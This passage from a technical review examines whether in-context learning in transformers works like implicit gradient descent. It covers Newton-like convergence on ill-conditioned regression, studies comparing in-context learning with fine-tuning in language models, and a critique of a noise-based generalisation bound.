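Ill-conditioned data provide a harder test because gradient descent slows down roughly in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Fu and colleagues gave half the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and rotated these directions at random for every prompt. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The 12-layer transformer, which could not plausibly carry out that many plain gradient steps, still performed like Newton's method after 21 iterations, the same number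 as on ordinary data.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations. The trained model is unlikely to follow that construction, which performs one iteration per layer and uses ReLU attention instead of softmax. BFGS, another second-order method, also progressed at a similar rate to the layers, and they conclude only that the model approximates some second-order method, not necessarily Newton's method.

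Much smaller models show a similar gap. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trains transformers with masked linear attention to fit a line to points. The average test error was 0.000058, about the same as four gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.5. But the known construction needs three layers to perform two steps, and the trained model appears too small to perform four. A companion paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), builds a transformer that computes the least-squares line directly, using layer normalisation for the division in the formula. Trained models only partly matched this design, and one training run may not have used normalisation for the division, so the direct solution doesn't fully describe these models either.

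### Is a learned preconditioner still gradient descent?

One can still defend the gradient descent interpretation, because Newton's method is itself a form of preconditioned gradient descent. If the preconditioner is the inverse of $S$, one gradient step reaches the least-squares solution exactly. Preconditioners also arise naturally in the theorems above about linear transformers, and in the version that *Context Collapse* proves, each layer has its own preconditioning matrix.

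But these matrices are part of the trained weights, so they are the same for every prompt. A fixed matrix can correct for steep directions only if they stay the same across prompts, and the random rotations in the ill-conditioned experiment change them with each prompt. Fu and colleagues add that a fixed preconditioner wouldn't explain the speed even on well-conditioned data, because each step would still multiply the error by a constant instead of squaring it.

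GD++ is hard to classify as either plain gradient descent or a second-order method. Its correction $I-\gamma S$ depends on the inputs in the prompt, so it uses curvature information that the weights cannot store in advance. Repeating it also triples the highest power of $S$ with each layer, whereas a plain gradient step raises the power by one and a Newton iteration roughly doubles it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), in which a variant of gradient descent imitates iterative Newton and reaches second-order speed. The experiments therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups found deep networks that beat plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature, and they disagree partly about what to call this.

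It is still unclear whether each layer applies the same preconditioner to every prompt. One could test this by estimating the implied weights at successive layers, as Fu and colleagues do, and computing the gradient of the inner loss at each. One would then look for a single matrix that converts the gradient at one layer into the change in weights made by the next, across many prompts with differently rotated inputs. If one matrix works for all of them, the layer is taking a first-order step with a learned preconditioner. If the matrix has to change with $S$, the layer is using second-order information.

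A less demanding test would raise the condition number in stages and count the layers needed to reach a given error. The number of layers should grow in proportion to the condition number for gradient descent, to its square root for conjugate gradient, and to its logarithm for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues tried two condition numbers, 1 and 100, and their results favour logarithmic growth. Testing more values and models of several depths would strengthen the evidence.

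### Classification and softmax attention

Language models choose among discrete tokens, so their task is closer to classification than to regression. Dragutinović and colleagues trained single attention layers on prompts with 100 labelled points on a sphere. Each prompt had five hidden class vectors, and each point took the class of the nearest vector. The inputs had five dimensions in the main comparisons.

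A trained linear layer closely matched one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. They agreed on individual prompts in the loss, the probability of the correct class and the spread of the predicted probabilities. Comparing individual prompts is a stricter test than comparing averages, which can agree even when two methods succeed on different prompts.

A trained softmax layer usually matched the kernel version of the step described earlier, in which the learning rate adapts to the demonstrations near the query. Two fitted numbers, the kernel width and the overall step size, were enough to describe the layer. Dragutinović and colleagues then tested the effects of the kernel width and the adaptive rate separately. The adaptive rate did not help much when the width was fixed at a poor value. A good width without the adaptive rate gave almost the same accuracy as the full layer, but the loss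 was worse because the predictions were less confident. The softmax layer's accuracy advantage over linear attention therefore came mostly from the kernel.

In some training runs, the layer attended to the most distant points and lowered the probability of their labels, instead of copying the labels of nearby points. This "elimination" strategy differs from the kernel step in the construction, although the architecture and task were the same. Even the usual strategy gives limited support to gradient descent, because these models had a single layer, which can equally be described as a kernel smoother.

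*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies several softmax layers and shows that each can take one normalised gradient step, whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. But the layer was trained to reproduce the result of one gradient step, then repeated to make a deeper network. Softmax layers can therefore learn the step when its result is the training target, but it remains open whether they would learn it when the only target is the correct label.

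### Training and testing on the same family of tasks

In nearly all these experiments, researchers trained and tested the model on the same family of tasks. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* explicitly defines such a model as the solution to an optimisation problem over a distribution of prompts. If every prompt is a random linear regression, the loss directly rewards a good regression algorithm. Finding that a transformer has learned one is evidence about what the architecture can represent and what training can find, but it is little evidence about what other training data would produce.

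The algorithm a transformer learns depends on the family of functions it is trained on. When Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions with only three nonzero weights, the model beat least squares and did about as well as the Lasso, a method designed for such functions. On small decision trees, it beat standard tree-fitting methods. In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, the ridge penalty varied with the noise in the training data. Gradient descent on a squared error looks like one of several procedures that suitable training can produce, most clearly when the network has a single linear layer and can do little else.

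Tests on shifted inputs provide limited evidence. The model in Garg and colleagues' experiments tolerated queries up to twice the usual size, but these prompts were still lists of numerical inputs and labels in the training format. Transformers and algorithms that agree on random prompts can also differ in ways that matter. Earlier work reviewed in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* found that adversarial prompts, built to make one model fail, transfer poorly to transformers trained from other random seeds and to classical algorithms. Only experiments on language models can show whether training on ordinary text produces any of these algorithms.

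## Comparisons with fine-tuning in pretrained language models

The best-known tests of the strong correspondence, which compare ICL with fine-tuning in the same language model, date from 2022 to 2024. They used models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and are outdated as a guide to present-day models, but they introduced most of the measures and objections still central to the debate. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, though none from the current frontier.

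### The original experiments

Dai and colleagues compared ICL with fine-tuning on six classification datasets, using GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and up to 32 demonstrations. The models had to classify the sentiment of a sentence in SST-2, SST-5 and MR, and whether a sentence is subjective in Subj. In AGNews they had to identify the topic of a news article, and in CB whether one statement follows from another.

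They made the fine-tuning as similar to ICL as they could. It changed only the matrices that produce keys and values, because demonstrations in a prompt affect the query only by supplying extra keys and values. It made one pass through the demonstrations, with one step for each, in the same order as in the prompt. They picked the demonstrations from seven random draws and the learning rate from 36 candidates, both by validation accuracy. The smaller model gave these accuracies:

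| Dataset | No demonstrations (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | ICL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| SST-5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

ICL was far more accurate than the fine-tuning it was supposed to match. It led by 19 points on SST-2, and in the larger model it led on five of the six datasets. These figures rule out the strict version of the correspondence, in which the two outputs agree for every query. At most, the two procedures change the model in similar ways, with ICL changing it more.

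The chosen learning rates also fit poorly with the idea of a single built-in procedure. For the smaller model, they ranged from 0.00016 on SST-5 to 0.2 on AGNews, a factor of 1,250. On SST-5, fine-tuning with any of the original 36 rates did no better than using no demonstrations, so Dai and colleagues had to search more finely.

They use four measures to argue that ICL and fine-tuning are similar. The first, recall to fine-tuning prediction, is the share of queries that ICL gets right among those the model gets wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning. It averaged 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

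Any accurate method would score well on this measure. On SST-2, the smaller model gets 29.5% of reviews wrong without demonstrations and 7.3% wrong with them, so ICL must correct at least 75% of the original errors, whatever fine-tuning does. The measure also ignores what ICL corrects and fine-tuning doesn't. Out of 872 reviews in SST-2, fine-tuning increased the number of correct answers by about 30, and ICL by about 194.

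The second measure compares how ICL and fine-tuning change the model's attention outputs. At each layer, the change from ICL is the attention output at the last token, scaled to a standard length, minus the output for the same query without demonstrations. The change from fine-tuning is calculated the same way from the fine-tuned model's output. The cosine similarity of the two changes averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one. For random changes, it was within 0.002 of zero. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but at 0.19 only about 3.5% of the squared length of either change is in the direction of the other.

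The other two measures concern attention scores. Dai and colleagues compared the pre-softmax scores that the last token gives to the query's own tokens. In the smaller model, the scores under ICL had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with those of the original model and 0.44 with those of the fine-tuned model. They also ranked the demonstration tokens by the attention implied by ICL and by fine-tuning. The rank correlation was 0.19, which means the two rankings agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

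Dai and colleagues' last piece of evidence was indirect and drew on momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent by averaging recent gradients. They added a similar running average of values to attention and trained two 350-million-parameter models, one with the extra term and one without. Average accuracy on six ICL tasks was 54.7% with the term and 51.9% without it. But the term also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models, so the improvement may have nothing to do with gradients.

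### Problems with the similarity scores

Deutch and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the scaling step in the attention-output measure creates spurious similarity. Their argument holds for random vectors in any high-dimensional space, but three dimensions are enough to illustrate it.

Let the attention output without demonstrations be (1, 0, 0). Suppose that ICL adds (0, 1.73, 0) to it and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). The two changes are perpendicular, so their similarity should be 0. The new outputs are (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73), both of length 2. Scaling them to length one gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87), and subtracting the original output gives

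$$(-0.5,\;0.87,\;0)\quad\text{and}\quad(-0.5,\;0,\;0.87).$$

The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.25. Scaling shrinks the original component in both outputs, so after the subtraction both appear to have moved away from the starting point in the same direction.

Two unrelated changes can therefore score higher than the averages of 0.19 and 0.23 in the original paper. If the random changes in the baseline were drawn directly, as Dai and colleagues describe, they lack the shared component, so the baseline wouldn't reveal the problem. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

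They made a similar correction to the attention score measure. The original measure compares the raw scores, which depend heavily on where the model started, so a fine-tuned model that moves in exactly the right direction but too far could lose similarity. Comparing the changes in the scores avoids this and gives an average similarity of 0.27.

Their most important addition was the baseline of untrained models. They ran the same measurements on a model with random weights, and on one that kept only its trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) and normalisation layers. Neither can learn in context. These are the averages over the five datasets they list for this test:

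| Model | Similarity of attention-output changes | Similarity of attention-score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, training made no difference or lowered the similarity. The scores for attention itself weaken the original claim less, because the trained model scored higher on average. Most of that difference comes from SST-5, where the trained model scored 0.31 and the untrained model 0.05. On MR and CB, the untrained model scored the same or slightly higher.

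Untrained models may show the similarity because in-context learning and fine-tuning both build their changes from the same demonstration tokens, passed through the same layers. Any network would then show some overlap. The trained model may still be carrying out gradient descent, but the baseline removes the main evidence that it is.

### Early layers and later errors

Deutch and colleagues also object that a forward pass lacks information that fine-tuning uses. In fine-tuning, the model first makes a prediction at its last layer. The error then propagates back through all the layers, so the update to layer 3 depends on the weights and activations of every layer above it. In a forward pass, layer 3 can use only the output of layers 1 and 2, for both query and demonstration tokens. They call this constraint layer causality.

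The objection is strong against any account in which each layer reproduces its own fine-tuning step. An early layer could do this only if it had an internal approximation of everything the later layers will compute. The objection is weaker against the claim that the final outputs match, because two networks can change in different places and still produce the same outputs. The paper acknowledges that its measures assume a match at every layer and can't exclude a looser one.

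To see how much this matters, they designed a version of gradient descent that satisfies the constraint. They pass each layer's output directly through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get an early prediction of the next token. They then update the layer with a gradient step on that prediction's error alone, without passing gradients back to the layers below.

This variant resembled ICL more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores, though both fell on AGNews. The variant's similarity was clearly higher than that of the untrained models for attention scores, but only slightly higher for attention outputs.

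These gains are modest, and they may not come from layer causality. The variant produces much larger gradients, so it changes the model more. Deutch and colleagues also reused the learning rates that the earlier study had tuned for ordinary fine-tuning. On attention scores, the variant did better in most of the first half of the network, but ordinary gradient descent did substantially better in layers 12 to 17. If the forward pass ran this algorithm, the similarity should be much higher than 0.17.

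### Output distributions in LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues looked at the model's outputs. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight demonstrations from AGNews, CB, SST-2 or RTE (another test of whether one statement follows from another). They then fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations for 200 passes, at four learning rates, using only the error on the labels.

They compared the results in three ways. Accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the vocabulary. Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two output distributions have in common. The third measure is the cosine similarity of the two distributions' probabilities on the shared tokens, divided by the square root of the number of top-ten tokens that are not shared. If four of the ten differ, for example, the score can't exceed 0.5.

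ICL and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Two ICL runs with the same demonstrations in different orders resembled each other more than either resembled a fine-tuned model. The gap was about the same in four models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The overlap results are harder to interpret because, in the paper's own comparisons of fine-tuned models at different learning rates and stages of training, most pairs also had little overlap. Low overlap with ICL therefore doesn't distinguish it from gradient descent, since two runs of gradient descent can differ just as much. A fairer comparison would first find the fine-tuned model closest to ICL and then test that model on new queries.

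Overfitting partly explains the accuracy gap. After fine-tuning on eight demonstrations, LLaMA-7B scored 42% on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. With 512 demonstrations, it scored 69% and 75%. The eight-example fine-tuning made hundreds of passes over the data, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass. But their single pass also fell far short of ICL, so neither short nor long fine-tuning has matched it.

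With one demonstration, however, the best fine-tuning setting for each dataset almost matched ICL's accuracy. Shen and colleagues don't accept this as support for the correspondence, because the best setting varied between datasets and the output distributions still differed. ICL also typically gained much more from a second demonstration than fine-tuning did. The researchers' caution seems justified, because one example improves accuracy less than several do, which leaves less room for any two methods to differ. A close match is also easy to find when there are several settings to choose from.

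Shen and colleagues also tested whether implicit gradient descent might change only part of the model, by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single middle or late layer. They found similar gaps. This is a limited test of the theory that in-context learning trains a small inner model, because that model's gradient is different from the gradient a value matrix receives from the language model's final prediction. They say that searching all possible parts of the network was computationally infeasible.

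### The argument from order

Shen and colleagues also give an argument that needs no similarity score. It has four steps:

1. If ICL is equivalent to some learning algorithm, the two give the same output for every query and every sequence of demonstrations.
2. Reordering the demonstrations must therefore change both outputs by the same amount.
3. Gradient descent averages the gradient over all the demonstrations, so their order has no effect on it.
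4. The order does affect ICL in real language models.

It follows that ICL is not equivalent to gradient descent. The reasoning is valid, and the fourth step is well established. Earlier work had already found that order has large effects, and we would expect some effect in any GPT-style model because each token can attend only to the tokens before it.

The third step holds only for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at once. In online gradient descent, the order can matter. Take a linear model with one weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two examples that disagree slightly, (1, 2) and (2, 2):

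| Method | Weight with (1, 2) first | Weight with (2, 2) first |
|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One online pass | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Deutch and colleagues answer the argument by noting that, in the online pass, the first example changes the error on the second, so the two steps can't be swapped. They also point out that the original experiments fine-tuned on one demonstration at a time. The argument therefore refutes a version of the claim that Dai and colleagues did not test.

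Shen and colleagues anticipated the reply and tested how sensitive each procedure is to the order of demonstrations. They put eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders and measured how much the probability of each token varied. The probabilities varied significantly more with ICL than with fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch, or by Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They found the same pattern in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

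This is better evidence against the correspondence, but the conditions made a difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning more likely. Sensitivity to order fell as fine-tuning went on, as one might expect if every run ends by fitting the same eight labels. The effect of order also depends strongly on the learning rate. In the example above, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the difference between the two orders from 0.04 to 0.0004. The largest rate Shen and colleagues used was 0.0005, whereas Dai and colleagues chose a rate 400 times larger, 0.2, for AGNews. The models and losses differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable. A single pass at a high learning rate would still be the proper test, because gradient descent is most sensitive to order under those conditions.

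If in-context learning and fine-tuning respond differently to the order of examples, that would rule out exact equivalence but not a partial resemblance. A forward pass also uses the positions of tokens in the prompt, which could add to the effect of order on top of anything that resembles a gradient step.

### One example against one gradient step

Some of the better evidence for a resemblance between in-context learning and fine-tuning comes from research on data selection. In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted a way to find out which training examples help a model most that used little compute. They scored each example by putting it in the prompt as a single demonstration and counting how many of 100 test questions had a more probable correct answer as a result. They then scored it again in the same way after taking one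 real gradient step on the example instead.

This matches one demonstration with one step, which is close to the original form of the claim. The test questions were instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request to write a poem. The rank correlation between the two scores depended on what kind of examples they ranked:

| Examples | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.61 | 0.36 |
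| Questions without a text | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Questions about a text | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary pre-training text | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When the examples and the test came from the same task, the examples that helped in a prompt tended to also help in training. In most other cases, the correlation between the two was close to zero. The gradient scores did not cause this drop, because a second gradient-based method still correlated with the real training step at 0.57 to 0.88 in all cases.

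Demonstrations normally come from the same task as the query, so the first row is the relevant one for ICL. The association it shows is real but has an obvious alternative explanation. An example that closely resembles the test questions is likely to help whether the model reads it or trains on it. Jiao and colleagues found that the correlation also fell within a task as the examples became less similar in content, which fits this explanation as well as it fits implicit gradient descent. The correlation was also lower in the larger and newer model, which isn't encouraging for the correspondence, although two models are too few to show a trend.

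### Activations and confidence in newer models

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on a set of demonstrations until it converged, then compared its attention outputs with those of the original model when the same demonstrations were in the prompt. The two sets of activations were not aligned. They agreed better near the first and last layers and poorly in the middle, where the researchers expect the model to process the demonstrations as a set.

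The two procedures also differed in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.3. With four demonstrations, Qwen3-4B gave these results:

| Task | ICL accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | ICL calibration error | Fine-tuned calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
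| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6 | 67.4 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| True-or-false reasoning (StrategyQA) | 66.0 | 52.4 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Science questions with relabelled choices | 87.7 | 88.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

On financial news, ICL and fine-tuning were about equally accurate, but the fine-tuned model's confidence was much further from its actual accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, where the answer includes written reasoning, ICL scored 76.4% and fine-tuning 70.9%.

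Mishra and colleagues then trained the weights to imitate ICL. For each demonstration, they put the others in the prompt and recorded the attention outputs. They trained the model to produce the same outputs from the query alone before fine-tuning it on the correct labels. Using the same four examples, this method reached 90.4% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 65.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

This fits well with the rewriting claim and poorly with the strong correspondence. When the loss is the distance to ICL's activations, gradient descent can find a weight change that reproduces much of what ICL does. But ordinary fine-tuning on the labels produced weight changes almost perpendicular to those from imitating ICL, whereas models trained first to imitate ICL and then fine-tuned shared on average 39% of their directions of change with models trained only to imitate it.

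The near-perpendicular result needs careful interpretation because any two small sets of directions in a very large space are nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them. Two separate runs of ordinary fine-tuning might also overlap little, so measuring their overlap would be a useful control. The differences in accuracy and calibration don't have this weakness.

### How the two procedures generalise

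A more practical way to tell ICL and fine-tuning apart is to compare what a model can infer from the same information with each. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts that it couldn't have seen in pre-training, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data.

The largest difference appeared on reversals. The training sentences described fictional celebrities with the name first, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. At test time, the model had to supply the name from the description. It was nearly always right with the dataset in its prompt but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model chose names that had appeared as the second half of some training sentence.

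This failure is unsurprising because a gradient step on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but raising the probability of A after B would not lower the loss. Attention over a prompt doesn't have this limitation, because the model can match the description in the question to the one in the prompt and then retrieve the name next to it.

ICL's advantage was smaller on other tests, though it was still much better at drawing conclusions from pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Its lead was noticeable but smaller on simple reversals with nonsense words. When the facts belonged to a larger system of 110 categories with shared properties, the fine-tuned model also managed some reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. ICL was hardly better than fine-tuning for categories with only one fact in the data.

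Lampinen and colleagues tested a single model, and their prompts contained whole collections of statements rather than input-label pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICL in the narrow sense. They do rule out the idea that reading a text has the same effect as fine-tuning on it. The gap is also too large to attribute to a badly chosen learning rate, since the fine-tuned model had learned the facts in one direction.

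Fine-tuning sometimes does at least as well as in-context learning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The task was to learn an artificial language, a set of strings that follow a made-up grammar. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to correct strings than to strings with a single error. They also chose the best number of training passes for each fine-tuned model, which some earlier comparisons had not done.

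Given enough examples, such as 512, all the models learned the language almost perfectly through fine-tuning. ICL usually did worse, and its results varied widely between models, though in three models of about 7 billion parameters it came close to fine-tuning. When some of the grammar's rules were changed for the test, the two methods did equally well, and both coped only with the smallest change. ICL was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. It did worst when the strings used tokens that were rare in the model's pre-training data, even though the grammar was the same.

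These findings and those of Lampinen and colleagues differ on whether in-context learning or fine-tuning works better, probably because the tasks differ. One requires picking up statistical patterns from many similar strings, and the other requires combining stated facts. For the correspondence between in-context learning and gradient descent, the relevant result is that in both studies the same model learned different things from the same data under the two procedures, regardless of which worked better.

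Ghosh and colleagues also measured the correlation between the losses of ICL and fine-tuning on individual strings. It was positive but always below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The correlation may be higher with few examples only because neither procedure has moved far from the original model, so both still predict much as it does. Gradient noise can't explain the disagreement, because both procedures used the same examples, and if ICL acted like fine-tuning on them, it would reproduce the noise too.

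### A smaller learner inside the model

The forward pass could still train some much simpler model on the demonstrations. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) tested this idea without examining the models' internals. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B up to 30 demonstrations, chosen for their similarity to the query. They then trained two simple classifiers on the same demonstrations: logistic regression, which fits a linear model by minimising its error, and nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the labels of the closest examples.

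On the two news datasets, the language models mostly gave the same answers as both classifiers. On SST-2 with ten demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% while the classifiers scored 72% and 73%, so most of its ability on this task must have come from pre-training. Agreement was highest when the demonstrations were most relevant to the query, and on average it was slightly higher with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu take this as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbours than like gradient descent.

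The contrast is not clear-cut. One gradient step from zero also weights labels by similarity, so a preference for nearest neighbours is compatible with it. Choosing demonstrations by similarity may also favour a similarity-based method. Both classifiers used text embeddings from a separate model, whereas any learner inside the language model would use that model's own features. Training the classifiers on the language model's activations would be a fairer test.

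Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited by Narnoli and Surdeanu, found that language models show an effect known from human learning, in which rare examples influence later behaviour more than common ones. They concluded that ICL involves some implicit learning driven by error. Gradient descent predicts this effect, because an example to which the model already assigns high probability produces a small error and hence a small update. Bayesian inference predicts it too, since surprising evidence shifts beliefs more. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to measure how the size of the shift varies with the degree of surprise.

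## The argument that implicit gradients are noisy with few shots or little pre-training

If a language model does learn in context by gradient descent, for which the evidence is mixed, noise in the implicit gradient might explain its errors on prompts with few examples. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with just SVD-Based Weight Pruning* and extend it to pre-training, writing that the noise "primarily stems from the shot number and the degree of model pre-training".

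The argument was meant to explain the surprising finding that removing most of a weight matrix's rank sometimes made a language model better at in-context learning. It models each layer as a noisy gradient step and includes the noise in a bound on generalisation error.

### Layers as steps

The starting point is linear attention and the algebra of Dai and colleagues. In layer $t$, the demonstrations contribute a matrix $\Delta W_t$, which is a sum of one outer product per demonstration. The layer multiplies the query's vector by this matrix, and the skip connection adds the result to the original vector. Two layers therefore multiply the query by $(1+\Delta W_2)(1+\Delta W_1)$. Theorem 1 in Yao and colleagues rewrites this product as a sum:

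$$G_t=\Delta W_t(1+W_{t-1}),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_0=0 .$$

If the quantities are single numbers, $\Delta W_1=0.5$ and $\Delta W_2=0.2$ turn a query of 1 into 1.5 and then 1.8, so the increments $G_1$ and $G_2$ are 0.5 and 0.3. Yao and colleagues call each $G_t$ an implicit gradient, so a network with $L$ layers takes $L$ steps.

Each outer product has rank one, so when one token contains a whole input-label pair, the rank of $\Delta W_t$ is at most the shot number. With four demonstrations, the update can respond to only four of the thousands of directions in which a query might point. Yao and colleagues use this limit to explain why the effect of pruning varies with the shot number. In a language model, each token adds its own outer product, so the limit is the number of demonstration tokens, which is much higher than the shot number.

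The theorem is correct, but it contains no loss function. Yao and colleagues point out that $G_t$ depends only on the current weights and the demonstrations, as a gradient does. The same is true of the updates in Newton's method and in many procedures that don't reduce any error. As with the additive sequence in Dherin and colleagues, "gradient" is only a name for the increments. The rest of the argument nevertheless treats each increment as an average of loss gradients.

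### A sample from a larger pool

Yao and colleagues assume that there is a threshold shot number $N$ at which the model produces its best implicit gradient. This ideal gradient $G$ is the average of $N$ single-example gradients $g_i$. A real prompt has only $b$ demonstrations, and its gradient is the average over those. They model the difference as Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance

$$C=\frac{N-b}{b(N-1)}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_ig_i^{\top}-GG^{\top}\Big).$$

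The bracket measures how much the single-example gradients disagree. The fraction in front is the share of that disagreement left after averaging over $b$ examples. For $N=20$, this share is 1 with one example, 0.16 with five, 0.05 with ten and 0 with twenty.

The formula is easy to check on the two demonstrations used earlier, (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label −1. One gradient step from zero at a learning rate of 1 gives these predictions for the query (1, 1):

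| Demonstrations in the prompt | Weights after the step | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Second only | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Both | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The two single-demonstration predictions average 0.5, and each differs from that average by 1.5, so their variance is 2.25. In the formula, $N=2$ and $b=1$ make the fraction equal to 1. The average squared prediction is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and subtracting 0.5² gives 2.25 again. The two results match because the formula holds exactly for any random draw without replacement from a fixed pool.

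*On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) derives the fraction for ordinary training. *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens* (Wang and Mao, 2022) provides the Gaussian model and the bound that Yao and colleagues adapt. In both papers, the pool is an actual training set, and stochastic gradient descent draws a new batch from it at every step.

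In a prompt, by contrast, the demonstrations stay the same in every layer, so the error from an unrepresentative sample never averages out. If ordinary training uses the first demonstration above and then the second, the weights go from (2, 0) to (2, −1), which gives the correct answer, 1. A network with only the first demonstration in its prompt would stay at (2, 0) and predict 2, however many layers it had. The noise model doesn't capture this, because it adds a separate random term at each layer.

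The larger pool is also hypothetical. Dherin and colleagues show that, in their simplified linear setting, the implicit update is exactly one step of full-batch gradient descent on the demonstrations. The gradient is therefore noisy only relative to other demonstrations the user might have chosen, not relative to the prompt itself. The supply of those other demonstrations is almost unlimited, so the fraction becomes $1/b$. It shrinks with every demonstration but never reaches zero, so there is no threshold.

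The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful for short prompts. Wu and colleagues cite tests in which gradient noise looked Gaussian only early in training and with batches of more than 256 examples, but the main pruning experiments used 8 to 15 demonstrations. This is a smaller problem, because Wu and colleagues also found that the shape of the noise hardly affects how well a trained network generalises, as long as the noise has the right covariance.

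Yao and colleagues justify the model partly by citing work in which ICL and stochastic gradient descent reached similar test performance. This justification is fair for some transformers trained on regression. But they also cite language-model experiments by Dai and colleagues in which ICL was far more accurate than fine-tuning.

### What the bound implies about noise

Theorem 2 in Yao and colleagues limits the generalisation error, which is the expected loss on new examples minus the loss on the examples used for learning. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the final weights reveal little about which examples produced them, the learner can't have fitted the quirks of those examples. The bound is

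$$\text{error}\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\Big[d\log\frac{A_t+\operatorname{tr}C_t}{d}-\log\det C_t\Big]} .$$

Here $R$ limits how much the loss can vary, $d$ is the number of entries in the weight matrix, and $A_t$ is an upper limit on the squared size of the implicit gradient. The trace $\operatorname{tr}C_t$ is the total variance of the noise. Yao and colleagues conclude that smaller implicit gradients generalise better, and that pruning helps by shrinking them.

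The bound does not show that noise is harmful, so it cannot explain why ICL is less accurate with few demonstrations. If the noise has the same variance $c$ in every direction, the bracket simplifies to $d\log(1+A_t/(dc))$, which gets smaller as $c$ grows. Noise lowers the bound because it hides which examples the learner saw. As the shot number approaches the threshold and the noise disappears, the bound goes to infinity. A small bound is compatible with low accuracy because a learner can have a small gap between its performance on new and old examples by doing badly on both.

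Smaller gradients also may not lower the bound. If a layer halves every single-example gradient, $A_t$ and $C_t$ both fall to a quarter of their size, and the changes in the two terms cancel exactly. Only the terms for later layers can change. The proof drops the learning rate on the grounds that scaling does not change mutual information.

The most serious problem is the requirement that $C_t$ be positive definite, which means that there must be some noise in every direction of the weight space. The gradients of $N$ examples can vary around their average in at most $N-1$ directions. A square matrix acting on vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million entries, so $N$ would have to be larger than that. Otherwise the determinant is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the bound is infinite. The two-demonstration example already shows the problem, since its covariance matrix is

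$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Wang and Mao make the same assumption for ordinary training. Counting only the directions in which the gradients vary might rescue the idea, but that would require a new proof.

### The threshold at 20 demonstrations

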